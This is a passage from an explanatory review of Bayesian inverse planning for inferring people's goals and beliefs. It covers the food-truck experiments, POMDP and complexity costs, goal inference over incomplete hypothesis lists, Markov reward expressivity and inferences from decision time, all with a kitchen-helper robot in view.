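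The correlation of 0.91 for desires mostly reflects differences between seven types of scenario, such as going straight to the near truck, or checking the far spot and coming back. People's desire ratings hardly varied within each type. After controlling for type, the correlation between the model's predictions for individual scenarios and the desire ratings was only 0.07, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Belief ratings varied more with the exact layout, and the corresponding correlation for them was 0.28.

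In Experiment 2, one path took the student past the north spot to the west spot and then back to the north. Most people inferred that the Burmese cart was in the north and the Afghan cart in the west. This makes sense if the student passed the Burmese cart to look for the Afghan one, found it closed and returned to the second choice. On another path, the student turned away from both the north and the west spots before heading east. People's ratings at the turn were already similar to those they gave when the student arrived, and the same was true of the model's ratings. A helper watching this student could have acted several steps before the student arrived.

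### The scenarios that did not fit

The figures for Experiment 1 cover 73 of the 78 scenarios. Baker and colleagues left out the other five because the student's path in them was inconsistent with rational agency. The student started to the right of the building and walked around its left side to check the far spot, although going around the right side was shorter, and no combination of beliefs and desires in the model makes the longer route efficient.

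In the 2011 paper, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum had plotted the five scenarios with the rest, and those five accounted for most of the model's largest errors. Leaving them out is reasonable for studying how people interpret rational action. But omitting them makes the model look more accurate than it would be for someone who sometimes takes a longer route than necessary, as people do in real kitchens.

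The 2011 paper reported correlations of 0.90 for desires and 0.76 for beliefs. It describes the same design and number of participants as Experiment 1, so the two papers appear to analyse the same ratings and shouldn't count as independent confirmation. The 2011 analysis used only the 54 scenarios in which the student finished the journey. It left out the scenarios that resemble online goal inference, in which the animation paused when the far spot came into view. Many participants said afterwards that these pauses had confused them, and their ratings of these scenarios varied more.

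### The cost of representing beliefs

In the mazes, the observer solved one MDP for each of three goals. In the food-truck model, the student's desires consist of a value for each of three trucks. The 2011 version allowed seven possible values per truck, from −20 to 100, which gives 7 × 7 × 7 = 343 possible sets of desires. Each set requires its own POMDP solution, and the observer must consider every set together with every initial belief the student might have had.

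Each solution is also larger, because an MDP policy needs one entry per state, while a POMDP policy has to cover every belief the actor might hold, and beliefs vary continuously. Describing a belief takes two numbers between 0 and 1 when there are three possibilities for the far spot, and 23 when there are 24 possible worlds. The plans are contingent, meaning that they specify what to do for each thing the actor might see. For example, a plan might be to go to the corner, continue if the Mexican truck is there, and otherwise turn back. For Experiment 2, the model computed a contingent plan for each possible world and each initial belief.

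Pöppel and Kopp (2018), in *Satisficing Models of Bayesian Theory of Mind*, measured how much computing time it takes to allow for uncertain beliefs. They had 122 people steer a smiley through small mazes. In some mazes, people could see everything. In others, they didn't know which of four exits was the one they wanted, or they could see only three squares in each direction. A model that allowed for all these kinds of uncertainty took about 553 times as long to evaluate each action as a model that assumed people knew everything.

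The full model took only about 0.04 seconds per action on Pöppel and Kopp's computer, while participants took about 0.59 seconds per move. The model could therefore have kept up, but only because Pöppel and Kopp had greatly reduced the number of beliefs it considered. Each of a maze's 260 squares could be open or a wall, so someone who couldn't see the maze might in principle have had any of about 1.85 × 10⁷⁸ layouts in mind. The model considered only two possibilities, that the person knew the maze or that they assumed every unseen square was open.

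Pöppel and Kopp also built a model that starts by assuming the person knows everything and revises that assumption only when the person's actions become too surprising. It took about 26 times as long to run as the simplest model, and it gave people's actions a higher probability on average than the full model did. Some participants took the best route without knowing it was the best, through luck or because the maze left them little choice, so assuming full knowledge predicted their moves well.

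A helper could also save effort by tracking only whether someone knows a fact, and not what they believe when they don't know it. Quillien and Taylor-Davies (2026), in *Factive mindreading reflects the optimal use of limited cognitive resources*, simulated observers that had to predict in which box someone would look for an item. The person might not have seen where the item went, or it might have been moved later, unseen. Observers that could process little information often did best by tracking only whether the person knew the item's current location. This worked well when unseen moves were rare. After an unseen move, these observers treated the person as ignorant and expected a random choice, but the person would usually go to the box where the item had been. In the kitchen, such a helper would realise that the cook doesn't know where the flour is, but wouldn't predict that the cook will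 go to the cupboard.

### What the model claims about people

Baker and colleagues present their model as an account of what people compute, not how they compute it. It seems implausible that people solve hundreds of POMDPs while watching a student look for lunch, but the model doesn't require this. Their program considers all the combinations of beliefs and desires together, but people could reach similar answers by alternating between the two. An observer might first assume that the student had no particular expectation, infer the student's desires from the whole path, and then use those desires to infer what the student believed at the start.

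This answers the psychological objection well, although Baker and colleagues leave testing such shortcuts to future work. It is less useful to someone building a machine that helps people, because the machine needs a specific procedure that runs in time, and the suggested shortcut uses the whole path, which isn't available while the person is still acting.

Baker and colleagues also note that optimal POMDP planning is intractable in general, but that approximate solvers, which they used in both experiments, can handle problems with millions of states. Such solvers may still be too slow for an observer that needs a solution for every set of desires it considers.

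Chandra and colleagues, including two of the food-truck model's creators, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum, raise a different limitation. They think the model captures how people reason about students and food trucks, but they don't regard it as a model of theory of mind itself. Its code mixes general rules about belief and choice with procedures for measuring the distance between parking spots or stopping the student at a wall. The programming language memo includes the general rules, and the programmer supplies the facts about each new setting. A kitchen robot's designers would still have to describe the kitchen, but they wouldn't have to rewrite the general rules.

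Baker and colleagues also suggest that people may overestimate one another's rationality. As evidence, they suggest that experiments showing irrational choices are so striking because the results contradict what we expect of ourselves and others.

### When people reason about each other

The student in the food-truck model never thinks about the observer. But a cook working with a robot may stand still at the counter because they expect the robot to bring the flour. To understand why the cook is waiting, the robot has to consider what the cook believes about it.

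*A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011) extends POMDPs to settings with more than one agent. In its interactive POMDP, each agent has beliefs about the physical world and about the other agent, including the other's beliefs and preferences. The paper's example is a game in which a tiger is behind one of two doors and a prize is behind the other. Players can open a door or listen for growls, which indicate the correct side 85% of the time. Whenever either player opens a door, the game places the tiger at random again, so earlier growls no longer help. Each player therefore has to estimate whether the other has heard enough to open a door.

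Agents' reasoning about each other's reasoning could continue without end, in which case exact solutions are generally not computable. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi therefore limit the number of levels. A level-0 agent treats others as noise in the environment, a level-1 agent models others as level-0 agents, and so on. Baker and colleagues describe their observer as a level-1 agent watching a level-0 student. If an agent considers up to M models of the other at each level, reasoning at level l requires solving on the order of M^l POMDPs. With ten models per level, that is about 10 POMDPs at level 1 and 1,000 at level 3.

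Researchers have tried several ways to reduce this work. *AutoToM* (2025) samples a single possible state at each level instead of considering all of them, and *NestRL* (2026) replaces the explicit belief updates with a learned summary of the interaction. *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) predicts the other agent's actions with nested MDPs, which reduces planning to polynomial time. This method works well if the other agent's senses are accurate, but it could not explain why a cook would look for the flour in the wrong place, because it assumes that the other agent can see the true state.

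## Why does the computation grow too large for real-time use?

Inverse planning takes more computation as the number of states, the number of possible goals and the uncertainty about the actor's beliefs increase. Changes in the scene add more by making stored policies obsolete. These effects multiply because each extra goal needs a plan that covers every state, and each extra possible belief needs a plan for every goal. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) calls it "deeply intractable" to compute the best plan for every goal in advance, except in the simplest problems.

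### The cost of one sweep

If each action has only one possible result, value iteration needs one calculation per action to update a state. A sweep through all the states then takes |A| × |S| steps, where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states. If results are random, the Bellman equation adds up the values of all possible next states. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (1996) gives |A| × |S|² steps per sweep in that case, or fewer if each action can lead to only a few states.

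The grid in the online maze experiment of Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum had 17 × 9 = 153 squares, and the alien had nine actions, so a sweep takes at most 1,377 steps if each action leads to only one square. If the alien could slip to a neighbouring square, a sweep would take about 12,400 steps. If every action could land it on any square, a sweep would take 210,681. A computer can complete any of these sweeps almost instantly.

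The number of sweeps depends on how far ahead the actor has to look. Correct values spread from the goal one step per sweep, so a goal 30 steps away needs at least 30 sweeps. Many MDPs discount the future, multiplying rewards by a factor slightly below 1 for each step of delay. Littman, Dean and Kaelbling give a worst-case number of sweeps for such MDPs in *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* (1995). That number increases about twentyfold when the factor rises from 0.9 to 0.99, because distant rewards then matter more.

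### Counting the states and goals of a kitchen

Suppose a kitchen has twelve objects that matter, such as plates, cups and a jug. Each can be in eight places, counting the table and the person's hands, and the person can stand in eight positions. The number of states is 8 multiplied by itself 13 times, or about 5.5 × 10¹¹. (Some of these are impossible, but excluding every state in which the person holds more than two objects still leaves 4.5 × 10¹¹.)

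If the person may want to put any non-empty set of these 12 objects on the table, there are 2¹² − 1 = 4,095 possible goals. Value iteration computes a value for every state under each of these goals.

| | Laboratory maze | Kitchen with twelve objects |
|---|---|---|
| States | 153 | 5.5 × 10¹¹ |
| Goals | 3 | 4,095 |
| Stored state values | 459 | about 2 × 10¹⁵ |
| Memory, at 4 bytes per value | under 2 kilobytes | about 9 petabytes |

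A computer that updated a billion state values per second would take about nine minutes to complete one sweep for one goal, and 26 days to complete one sweep for every goal. In the Minecraft missions, the players took an action every 0.6 seconds. A thirteenth object would multiply the number of states by eight and double the number of goals, making the table 16 times as large.

This kitchen is still simple. It has no stove, no dirty dishes and no second person, and every goal is a set of objects on a table. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* points out that the set of possible goals may be infinite in open-ended settings, and then no observer can plan for them all.

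### Uncertain beliefs and changing scenes

The count assumes that the person knows where everything is. If they may be wrong, the observer also has to consider where they think each object is. Even a person who is certain of every location could believe in any of 8¹², or about 69 billion, arrangements. If the person is unsure, describing their beliefs takes almost 69 billion numbers, compared with 23 for the three food carts.

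The description shrinks to 84 numbers, seven for each object, if the person's beliefs about different objects are independent. But people's beliefs about objects are often linked. A cook who finds one plate missing from the cupboard will suspect that the other plates have moved too.

Changes in the scene cause a different problem, because a stored policy solves only one particular MDP. If someone moves the jug, the observer can look up another entry in the same table, since the jug's location is part of the state. But a chair left in the aisle changes the effects of walking, which makes the stored values wrong for every route that passes it. A helper robot can cause the same problem by standing in the way. The modeller could add such obstacles to the state in advance, but each one would enlarge the table. A chair with ten possible positions, or none, would make it 11 times as large.

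Starting value iteration from the old values doesn't always save much time. When the chair blocks a short route, the old values are too high, and each sweep lowers the best of them by only the penalty for one step. If the detour is 20 steps longer, the correction takes about 20 sweeps.

### What the complexity results mean

Complexity theory studies how the time needed to solve a problem grows with the size of its description, n. Researchers usually call a problem tractable if some method solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n². Zeppi and Blokpoel (2017), in *Mindshaping the world can make mindreading tractable*, compare two methods on an imagined computer. When n is 50, a method that takes n² steps finishes in 25 milliseconds, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs 130,312 days.

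Littman and colleagues explain that linear programming, a general optimisation method, can solve ordinary MDPs in time polynomial in the number of states, the number of actions and the number of digits needed to write down the costs and probabilities. But in the kitchen, the number of states is exponential in the number of objects, and the thirteen variables that describe a state produce 5.5 × 10¹¹ combinations. *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems* proves that if the description of a system is very succinct, no method can compute the best policy in time polynomial in the length of the description. This result does not depend on the unproven conjecture that P and NP differ, as the usual case against fast methods for NP-hard problems does.

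Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis showed in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) that solving an MDP is also "complete for P", which means that splitting the work among many processors probably can't speed it up dramatically. Parallel methods can, however, solve deterministic MDPs very fast. An observer can also give each goal to a separate computer, since the plans for different goals don't depend on one another. With 4,095 computers, a sweep of the kitchen would take nine minutes instead of 26 days, which is still far too slow for real-time use.

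POMDPs are harder to solve than MDPs. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that finding the best policy for a POMDP over a limited number of steps (a finite horizon) is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and the PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in that class. They are even less likely than NP-complete problems to have polynomial-time solutions. There is therefore probably no method that can quickly find the exact best plan in every case where a cook might be wrong about the kitchen.

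Considering only simple plans reduces the difficulty, but not by enough to make the problem easy. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* shows that finding the best policy with a short description belongs to a lower complexity class than the general problem, but that class still contains all of NP. Even calculating the expected reward of a given small policy is hard.

With no limit on the number of steps, the problem is undecidable. In 1999, Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved that no algorithm can always determine whether a POMDP has a plan that reaches a given expected reward. This matters less for a kitchen helper, because preparing a meal takes a limited number of steps and a finite horizon is usually enough. If future rewards are discounted, an algorithm can still get as close to the best value as the modeller wants, even without a step limit.

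### Inferring several goals at once

Inference can be intractable even when the planning is already done. In *A computational-level explanation of the speed of goal inference*, Blokpoel, Wareham and colleagues (2013) asked how people can infer goals so quickly if Bayesian inference is intractable in general. They again left out the planning and analysed only the search for the most probable combination of goals.

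The maze models are tractable because they allow only one goal at a time, or one subgoal on the way to a final goal, but people often want several things at once. In an example from Blokpoel's 2010 thesis, a boy rejects a sour apple and eats a candy bar, and his mother infers that he was hungry and also wanted something sweet. If hunger has three levels and the wish for something sweet is present or absent, there are six combinations. Twenty yes-or-no goals have about a million combinations, and 40 have about a trillion.

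A problem with many combinations can still be easy if some method avoids checking them all. The proof that this version is NP-hard turns a well-known logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into goal inference. The puzzle is to decide whether a set of yes-or-no variables can satisfy every condition on a list, where each condition can be satisfied in up to three ways. Each variable becomes a goal, and each condition becomes an observed action. Taking out the milk, for example, might make sense only if the person wants pancakes, wants tea, or doesn't want to save the milk for tomorrow. A combination of goals that explains every action also solves the puzzle, so a fast method for inferring goals would be a fast method for 3-SAT.

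Blokpoel and colleagues then looked for restrictions that make the inference fast. They count a restriction as successful if the running time grows only polynomially with the size of the rest of the problem, however steeply it grows with the restricted quantities. In Zeppi and Blokpoel's summary of the results, "values" are the options for one goal, such as tea, coffee or nothing for the goal of having a drink.

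| Restrictions imposed together | Result |
|---|---|
| Few observed actions, few available actions, few simultaneous goals | Still intractable |
| Few observed actions, few available actions, few values per goal | Still intractable |
| Few simultaneous goals, few values per goal | Tractable |
| One combination of goals is very probable, few values per goal | Tractable |

Both tractable cases require each goal to have few possible values. With 1,000 values per goal, two simultaneous goals have a million combinations and four have a trillion. Blokpoel and colleagues had earlier concluded that having few simultaneous goals was enough for tractability, but the published proofs assumed a fixed limit on the number of values.

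According to the last row of the table, inference is fast when the actions clearly point to one combination of goals. This row is the least useful to a helper, because the actions are usually ambiguous early in a task, when help matters most.

Zeppi and Blokpoel asked whether culture could supply the missing restrictions. Habits and rituals might lead people to pursue fewer goals at once, and teaching and social norms might make actions less ambiguous. They found no known cultural process that limits the number of values per goal. An engineer can impose such a limit by giving the robot a menu of ten dishes. Inference over the menu is then fast, but the robot still has to plan for every dish.

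### Does this rule out real-time use?

NP-hardness and PSPACE-completeness describe the worst case. They imply that some instances are probably hard for any method, but a problem from a real kitchen may not be one of them. Littman and colleagues found the complexity results then available "of marginal use to practitioners". Madani (2002) proved in *Polynomial Value Iteration Algorithms for Deterministic MDPs* that value iteration can need on the order of n² sweeps to find the cycle with the highest average reward in a problem with n states. In Madani's experiments on random, sparsely connected problems, value iteration converged much faster.

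Value iteration updates all 5.5 × 10¹¹ of the kitchen's states in every sweep, however easy the case is. Only methods that compute a value for every state have to do this much work. Someone who carries three plates to the table passes through perhaps 30 states on the way, and a method that planned only around those states could ignore almost all the others. Tan Zhi-Xuan's *2024 faculty research statement* reports inverse planning that runs faster than real time with hundreds of possible goals. The large state count is therefore a strong argument against solving the complete MDP for each goal, but a much weaker one against inverse planning itself.

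An approximate answer may also be good enough, but Blokpoel's thesis notes that even approximating the most probable explanation is intractable in general. It adds that if people approximate, the approximation is the better model of what they do, and researchers should specify it and check whether it is tractable. The food-truck model, at least, matched people's judgements well using approximate solvers.

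Precomputation is the simplest way to avoid delays. If the layout is fixed and the goals are known, the observer can solve every MDP overnight and look up the values during the day. This works well when the state is little more than a person's position. A building with 10,000 floor squares and 50 destinations needs 500,000 stored values, or about 2 megabytes, and predictors of this size run in real time. Precomputation fails if the table is too large to fill in overnight, if the person has a goal that nobody listed, or if the scene changes in a way that the state doesn't record.

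For actors with uncertain beliefs, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that even unlimited computing in advance would most likely not allow an efficient program to follow the best POMDP policy as events unfold. Like the other results, this result applies to exact solutions in the worst case.

### Factored and hierarchical MDPs

Littman and colleagues observe that the standard algorithms make little use of a problem's structure. A kitchen has a lot of structure, since picking up a cup doesn't move the plates. A factored MDP uses this structure by describing the state as a set of variables and specifying which variables affect each one. In the twelve-object kitchen, an object's next place depends on its present place, the person's position and the action. For each action, that makes 8 × 8 = 64 cases per object, or 768 for all twelve. An unstructured description would have to list the action's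 result in each of the 5.5 × 10¹¹ states.

A compact description doesn't guarantee a compact solution, as the result on succinct descriptions shows. The objects may move independently, but fetching each one takes the same person's time, so the best way to fetch one can depend on where all the others are. Practical methods therefore approximate the value of a state, often as a sum of small terms. If each object had one term that depended only on its place and the person's position, 768 numbers would cover all 4,095 goals, because the observer could add up the terms for the objects in each goal.

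The approximation can miss important evidence. Suppose a cupboard is four steps from the table. A cook has taken a cup from it and is one step towards the table, but left a plate behind. If the cook wants both on the table, turning back for the plate now saves two steps compared with turning back after another step, so softmax choice with β = 1 gives turning back a probability of 0.88. In the sum, a step towards the table brings the cup one step closer to its destination and takes the cook one step further from the plate. These effects cancel out, so each direction gets a probability of 0.5. An observer using the sum would miss that walking on is strong evidence that the cook doesn't want the plate. Adding a term for each pair of objects could correct this, but it would take about 34,000 more numbers, and the modeller would have to know that pairs matter.

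A hierarchical MDP divides the task into subtasks, such as fetching the jug. Walking to the jug and back is a separate, small planning problem. The upper level only chooses the order of the subtasks, so it needs to record only which objects are already on the table and where the person is, which gives 2¹² × 8 = 32,768 states. Storing values for all 4,095 goals would take about half a gigabyte, and the computer from the earlier example could recalculate them in about two seconds if an object turned up somewhere new. That is a little slow for predicting someone who acts every 0.6 seconds, but much faster than 26 days per sweep.

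The reduction in computation depends on the person dividing the task as the modeller does. A hierarchy in which each subtask must finish before the next begins can't represent a cook who puts the kettle on, gets the bread while the water heats and picks up a spoon on the way. The observer would interpret the detour for the spoon as an error or a change of plan. Allowing subtasks to overlap fixes this, but brings back many of the states that the hierarchy removed.

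*Too many cooks* applies inverse planning to the subtasks of shared cooking. Each agent infers what the others are working on, then joins in or does something else. The agents all know the recipe, so they only have to infer who is doing which subtask. A helper who doesn't know the recipe would have to consider the subtasks of every dish on the menu, but many dishes share subtasks. Someone fetching eggs, for example, will probably need a bowl whether they are making a frittata or a soufflé.

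## What if the person's goal or situation is not in the model?

Before the first observation, the modeller must decide which goals the person might have, which facts the state records, which actions are available, and the cost and effect of each action. The observer then interprets everything the person does in these terms. If something important is missing, the observer still gets the best of the available explanations, which may be wrong, with no warning that anything is missing.

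| What the modeller fixes | What the model leaves out | What the observer may wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | The cook is making waffles, but the menu lists only pancakes and muffins | The cook is making pancakes |
| State variables | The milk has gone off, but the state records only where it is | A cook who puts the milk back is making something without milk |
| Actions | The cook can ask someone else to fetch the eggs | A cook who doesn't go for the eggs doesn't need them |
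| Costs | The floor in front of the fridge is wet | A cook who steps around the wet patch isn't going to the fridge |
| Effects of actions | The oven takes ten minutes to heat up | A cook who turns it on before mixing anything wants to reheat leftovers |

Including a state variable can help even if the robot can't observe it. If the state records whether the milk is fresh, and the robot treats this as unknown, then a cook putting the milk back is evidence that it has gone off. People used the student's path in the same way to work out where the food carts were. But every extra yes-or-no variable doubles the number of states, so the modeller can't include them all and has to guess which facts would change what a sensible cook does.

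### Bayes' rule with a closed list

Bayes' rule can't reveal that the list of goals is incomplete, because its last step scales the probabilities of the listed goals to add up to one. Suppose the model lists two dishes a cook might be making, equally likely at first, and the cook has taken three actions. Someone making the first dish would take these actions with probability 0.001, and someone making the second with probability 0.0001. The first dish is now ten times as likely as the second, so the model gives it a probability of 91%, even though the actions had a low probability under both dishes.

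Neither dish fits the actions well, though. Someone choosing at random among five possible actions at each step would produce these three with probability (1/5)³, or 0.008, which is eight times the probability under the better-fitting dish. Scaling the probabilities to sum to 1 hides this, since likelihoods of 0.5 and 0.05 would also have given 91%.

A simple fix is to add a third hypothesis, "none of these", with a prior of 0.1, under which the person chooses randomly among the five actions.

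| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood of the three actions | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| First dish | 0.45 | 0.001 | 35% |
| Second dish | 0.45 | 0.0001 | 3% |
| None of these | 0.10 | 0.008 | 62% |

The robot now has a reason to wait or ask before it fetches anything. But "none of these" doesn't identify what the cook is making, and it gives all five possible next actions equal probability, so the robot can't tell what to fetch. The cook might have an unlisted goal, be making the first dish badly, or be responding to something the state doesn't include.

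The repair also misses any unlisted goal that begins like a listed one. If the cook is making waffles, and someone making pancakes would have a 60% chance of taking each of the first three steps, the probability of "none of these" ends up below 1%. The robot will then predict pancakes with high confidence until the cook takes out the waffle iron.

The 62% also depends on the prior and the number of actions in the model, both of which are hard to justify. With a prior of 0.01 instead of 0.1, it falls to 13%. If the modeller adds five more actions that nobody making either dish would take, it falls to 17%, because a random choice among ten actions is less likely to produce what the cook did.

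### Goals built from parts

An observer can try to build an unlisted goal from familiar parts instead of treating the behaviour as random. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum's M3 does this to a small extent by allowing one subgoal on the way to a final goal. *Modeling Human Understanding of Complex Intentional Action* (Nakahashi, Baker and Tenenbaum, 2015) allows several subgoals in a row and doesn't fix the number of such sequences in advance.

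The experiment used a warehouse with three destinations and nine items in three rows. Each job had one destination and one or more item lists, with at most one item from each row. On every delivery, the worker followed one of the lists and could pick up extra items that added no steps. Twenty-nine people watched eight paths for each of 22 jobs and worked out how many lists the job had and what was on them.

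The model sorts the paths into groups that share a list. Before it considers where a path goes, the chance of joining a group is proportional to the number of paths already in it, and starting a new group has a fixed weight of 0.015. For the last of eight paths, the chance of a new list is about 1 in 470, so the model adds one only if the existing lists explain a path very badly.

The full model's answers correlated with people's at 0.973. A version that considered each path separately reached 0.644, and a rule that listed every item the worker passed through reached 0.495. In one job, every path detoured to item 5 but also passed through other items. People and the full model inferred a list containing only item 5, while the alternatives inferred more lists than necessary. In another job, no path included a detour. People and the full model still identified both lists, because the same items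 turned up too often to be a coincidence.

Planning still requires little computation because a variable for the current subgoal divides each delivery into separate legs, as in a hierarchical MDP. Twelve solutions, one per item and destination, cover all 63 possible lists for each of the three destinations.

Nakahashi and colleagues then simulated a helper that learned the lists from earlier deliveries, watched the start of a new one and fetched an item once it was likely enough to be needed. After only a few observed deliveries, the workers did almost as well as with a helper that knew the lists from the start. However, the simulated workers always took the best action, which makes them easier to help than people.

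This model does not fix the number of lists in advance, but it does fix the items they can contain. It can infer that a job needs items 2 and 8, but not that the worker is looking for a dropped glove. It also does not account for the possibility that people may prefer lists that take less effort, which Nakahashi and colleagues name as a limitation.

### Suggesting goals and testing them

*Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* describes a model that searches a larger set of possible goals. The model uses a cue to suggest a few goals, then tests them with inverse planning. The paper tests it on Block Words, a game in which observers guess what word someone is spelling by stacking lettered blocks. Earlier versions of the task gave observers 5 to 20 words to choose from. In this version, the word could be any English word of three to eight letters that the blocks could spell, which left between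 145 and 807 candidates.

After each action, the model does the following:

1. It proposes words that would complete the letters stacked so far, using statistics about which letters tend to occur together.
2. For each new word, it plans how someone would spell it and calculates how well this explains all the actions so far. It then divides by the probability of proposing that word, so that words don't gain an advantage just because they come to mind easily.
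3. It updates its earlier guesses using the latest action.
4. It samples from the guesses according to their weights and keeps only a small number.

For example, someone stacks I on top of N and K, which suggests "pink". Then they put T on top of P. The letters I, N and K still suggest "pink", but someone spelling it wouldn't have covered the P, so the planning step makes "pink" much less likely.

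One hundred people each saw 8 of the 16 scenarios. Whenever the animation paused, they could type any number of guesses and delete old ones, but extra guesses reduced their bonus for a correct answer. In scenarios like the "pink" example, both people and the full model were considerably more accurate than a model that relied on the letters alone. This gap in accuracy is better evidence that people use planning than the small differences in overall fit are.

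In other scenarios, the first few letters were misleading. People who had thought of "atom" or "custom" tended to stick with it, and so did the model when it kept only two guesses at a time. The experimenters excluded about a fifth of the responses, mostly because participants had added guesses without removing any. They treated this as a failure to follow instructions, but some of those participants may have been reluctant to give up an earlier idea. People's guesses overlapped more with each other's (0.44) than the model's did (0.35).

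The goals are still not fully open-ended, because the model takes its words from a dictionary and can't infer a word that isn't in it. It also divides all the probability among the few guesses it keeps, as happened with the two dishes.

In *MindZero*, Zhang and colleagues train a language model to write its own hypotheses about a person's goal, instead of choosing from a fixed list, and to give each one a probability. These probabilities still add up to one, so a wrong hypothesis can get a high probability when the true goal is missing from the set, although the model can write a different set at the next step. Goals that violate common sense, such as putting food in the dishwasher, get a low prior. This usually saves time, but makes it harder to recognise someone who really has such a goal. *AutoToM* also changes which mental variables the model contains.

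### Goals that depend on the past

Some goals don't fit into an ordinary MDP even if the modeller thinks of them. Suppose a cook wants lemon in exactly one course, either the starter or the dessert. The state records which course the cook is preparing. Let x be the reward for adding lemon to the starter and y the reward for adding it to the dessert, with no reward for leaving it out.

Lemon in the starter alone earns x, in the dessert alone y, in both x + y, and in neither 0. No choice of x and y works, because y has to be negative for lemon in the starter alone to be better than lemon in both, but positive for lemon in the dessert alone to be better than no lemon. If the cook alternates between the two courses from one meal to the next, the closest fit is a cook who doesn't care about lemon, so after seeing lemon go into the starter, the observer would still think it might go into the dessert.

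Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, prove that some tasks cannot be expressed by any Markov reward, meaning a reward that depends only on the present state and action, or also on the next state. Such tasks exist whether a task is specified as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of whole sequences of states and actions. One example is to always move in the same direction on a grid, where the state is the agent's position. Going north everywhere is acceptable, and so is going east everywhere, but no Markov reward makes both policies better than every mixture of the two. The paper is about giving tasks to learning agents, but the result also matters to an observer whose candidate goals are reward functions.

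These cases are not especially rare. Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets had no suitable reward. They also give an algorithm that finds a suitable reward or determines that none exists, in time polynomial in the size of the task and environment. A modeller could use it to check a small model, but the twelve-object kitchen has too many states.

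A modeller can include any relevant history in the state. If the state records whether the cook has already used lemon, the model can reward adding it to the dessert only when the starter had none. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) explains that the limits Abel and colleagues found apply to rewards defined on the same states as the environment. The grid task also becomes possible if the state includes the direction of the last step, though this requires about four times as many states.

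This reply is correct in principle, but recording everything would require far too many states. With five actions per step, there are about 95 trillion possible sequences of 20 actions. A modeller therefore has to choose a summary of the past, and even ten yes-or-no facts would multiply the number of states by 1,024. The lemon example needs only one such fact, but the modeller has to know before the cook starts that lemon matters. This is much the same difficulty as having to list the possible goals in advance.

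Another option is to keep the same states and use several rewards at once. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that this can characterise any set of deterministic policies, but does not give an algorithm for checking whether a particular set of rewards does so.

### What a pause can reveal

The ordinary MDP also does not represent the time someone spends thinking. Its actor plans instantly, so a pause can only appear as a decision to stay put. Suppose the actor in the corridor example, halfway between goals A and B, can also stand still at a cost of 1. With β = 1, the probability of standing still is about 0.24 under either goal, so the probabilities of A and B don't change however long the actor hesitates.

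People do infer preferences from hesitation. If a friend instantly chooses a film over a hike, but takes a while to choose the film over a museum, we can guess that they prefer museums to hiking. *A rational model of people's inferences about others' preferences* (Gates, Callaway and colleagues, 2021) explains this with a drift diffusion model, a standard model of decision times. In this model, the chooser gathers noisy evidence for one option over the other until the evidence reaches a threshold. Evidence builds up faster when the preference is stronger. An observer can use Bayes' rule to infer the strength of the preference from the choice and the time it took.

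In the first experiment, 415 people watched videos of someone choosing between two bowls after 3, 5, 7 or 9 seconds. Each extra second lowered the inferred strength of the preference by about 2.9 points on a scale from 0 to 50. In a second experiment, the chooser picked A over B in 3 seconds and A over C in 9. These choices alone don't show whether the person prefers B or C, but when 478 participants were asked which of the two the person would choose, they leaned towards C on average, with a mean rating of 58, where 50 meant no difference. The mean was between 72 and 75 when the choices alone determined the answer. Further experiments showed that people infer less from timing when they know that the chooser is careless.

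Timing seems to help less when observers can see many choices. Bavard, Stuchlý and colleagues (2024), in *Humans can infer social preferences from decision speed alone*, recorded 16 people deciding how to divide points between themselves and someone else. Forty-six observers then estimated how generous each person was after seeing 12 of that person's decisions. Their estimates correlated with the true preferences at 0.41 when they saw only the response times and at 0.84 when they saw only the choices. Seeing the response times as well as the choices left the correlation at 0.84. A kitchen robot might therefore gain little from timing late in a task, but a pause early on may be useful because it comes before the action that would reveal the goal.

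A pause can also reveal what is happening in someone's mind. Berke, Tenenbaum and colleagues studied this in *Thinking about Thinking as Rational Computation* using Rush Hour, a puzzle in which players slide cars out of the way to free a red one. Participants saw a puzzle, a pause and then the solution. In one experiment, they judged how much of the pause the solver had spent daydreaming, and in another, how much of the solution the solver had remembered. A 30-second pause before solving a hard puzzle suggests thinking, but the same pause before solving an easy one suggests daydreaming.

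Their model estimates how many moves a sensible solver would have to consider, allows about 1.8 seconds for each, and compares the total with the pause. Its correlations with people's judgements were 0.92 for daydreaming and 0.90 for remembering, compared with 0.67 and 0.23 for a rule based only on the number of moves in the solution. That rule was bound to do badly because it ignored the length of the pause, and a fairer test would have combined the two. The solver was fictional and the experimenters set the pauses, so the results show how people interpret pauses, not whether they are right. An earlier study by two of the same researchers, *Thinking about thinking through inverse reasoning*, reports that a similar model predicted how people explain an agent's pauses in a maze.

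To use pauses in goal inference, the observer would replace the probability of an action with the joint probability of the action and the delay before it. Suppose a cook pauses for a long time before reaching into the cupboard. If, to invent some numbers, a quarter of cooks making a soufflé would pause that long at this point, but only one in twenty making pancakes would, an observer who started with equal probabilities would give the soufflé a probability of 83%. If a distraction such as a phone also causes such a pause one time in five, whatever the dish, that probability drops to about 63%. An observer that doesn't allow for distractions will infer too much from the delay.

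The observer also needs to know how much thought each goal requires. According to *People Reconstruct Others' Cognitive Processes by Representing Their Minds as Computational Systems*, people estimate this partly by thinking through the problem themselves. A robot could estimate it from how much computation its own planner uses, but only if the planner searches similarly to a person. When Berke and colleagues replaced their solver with one that searched possible moves systematically, without prioritizing promising ones, the correlations fell to 0.84 and 0.76.

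## What happens when people plan badly or make mistakes?

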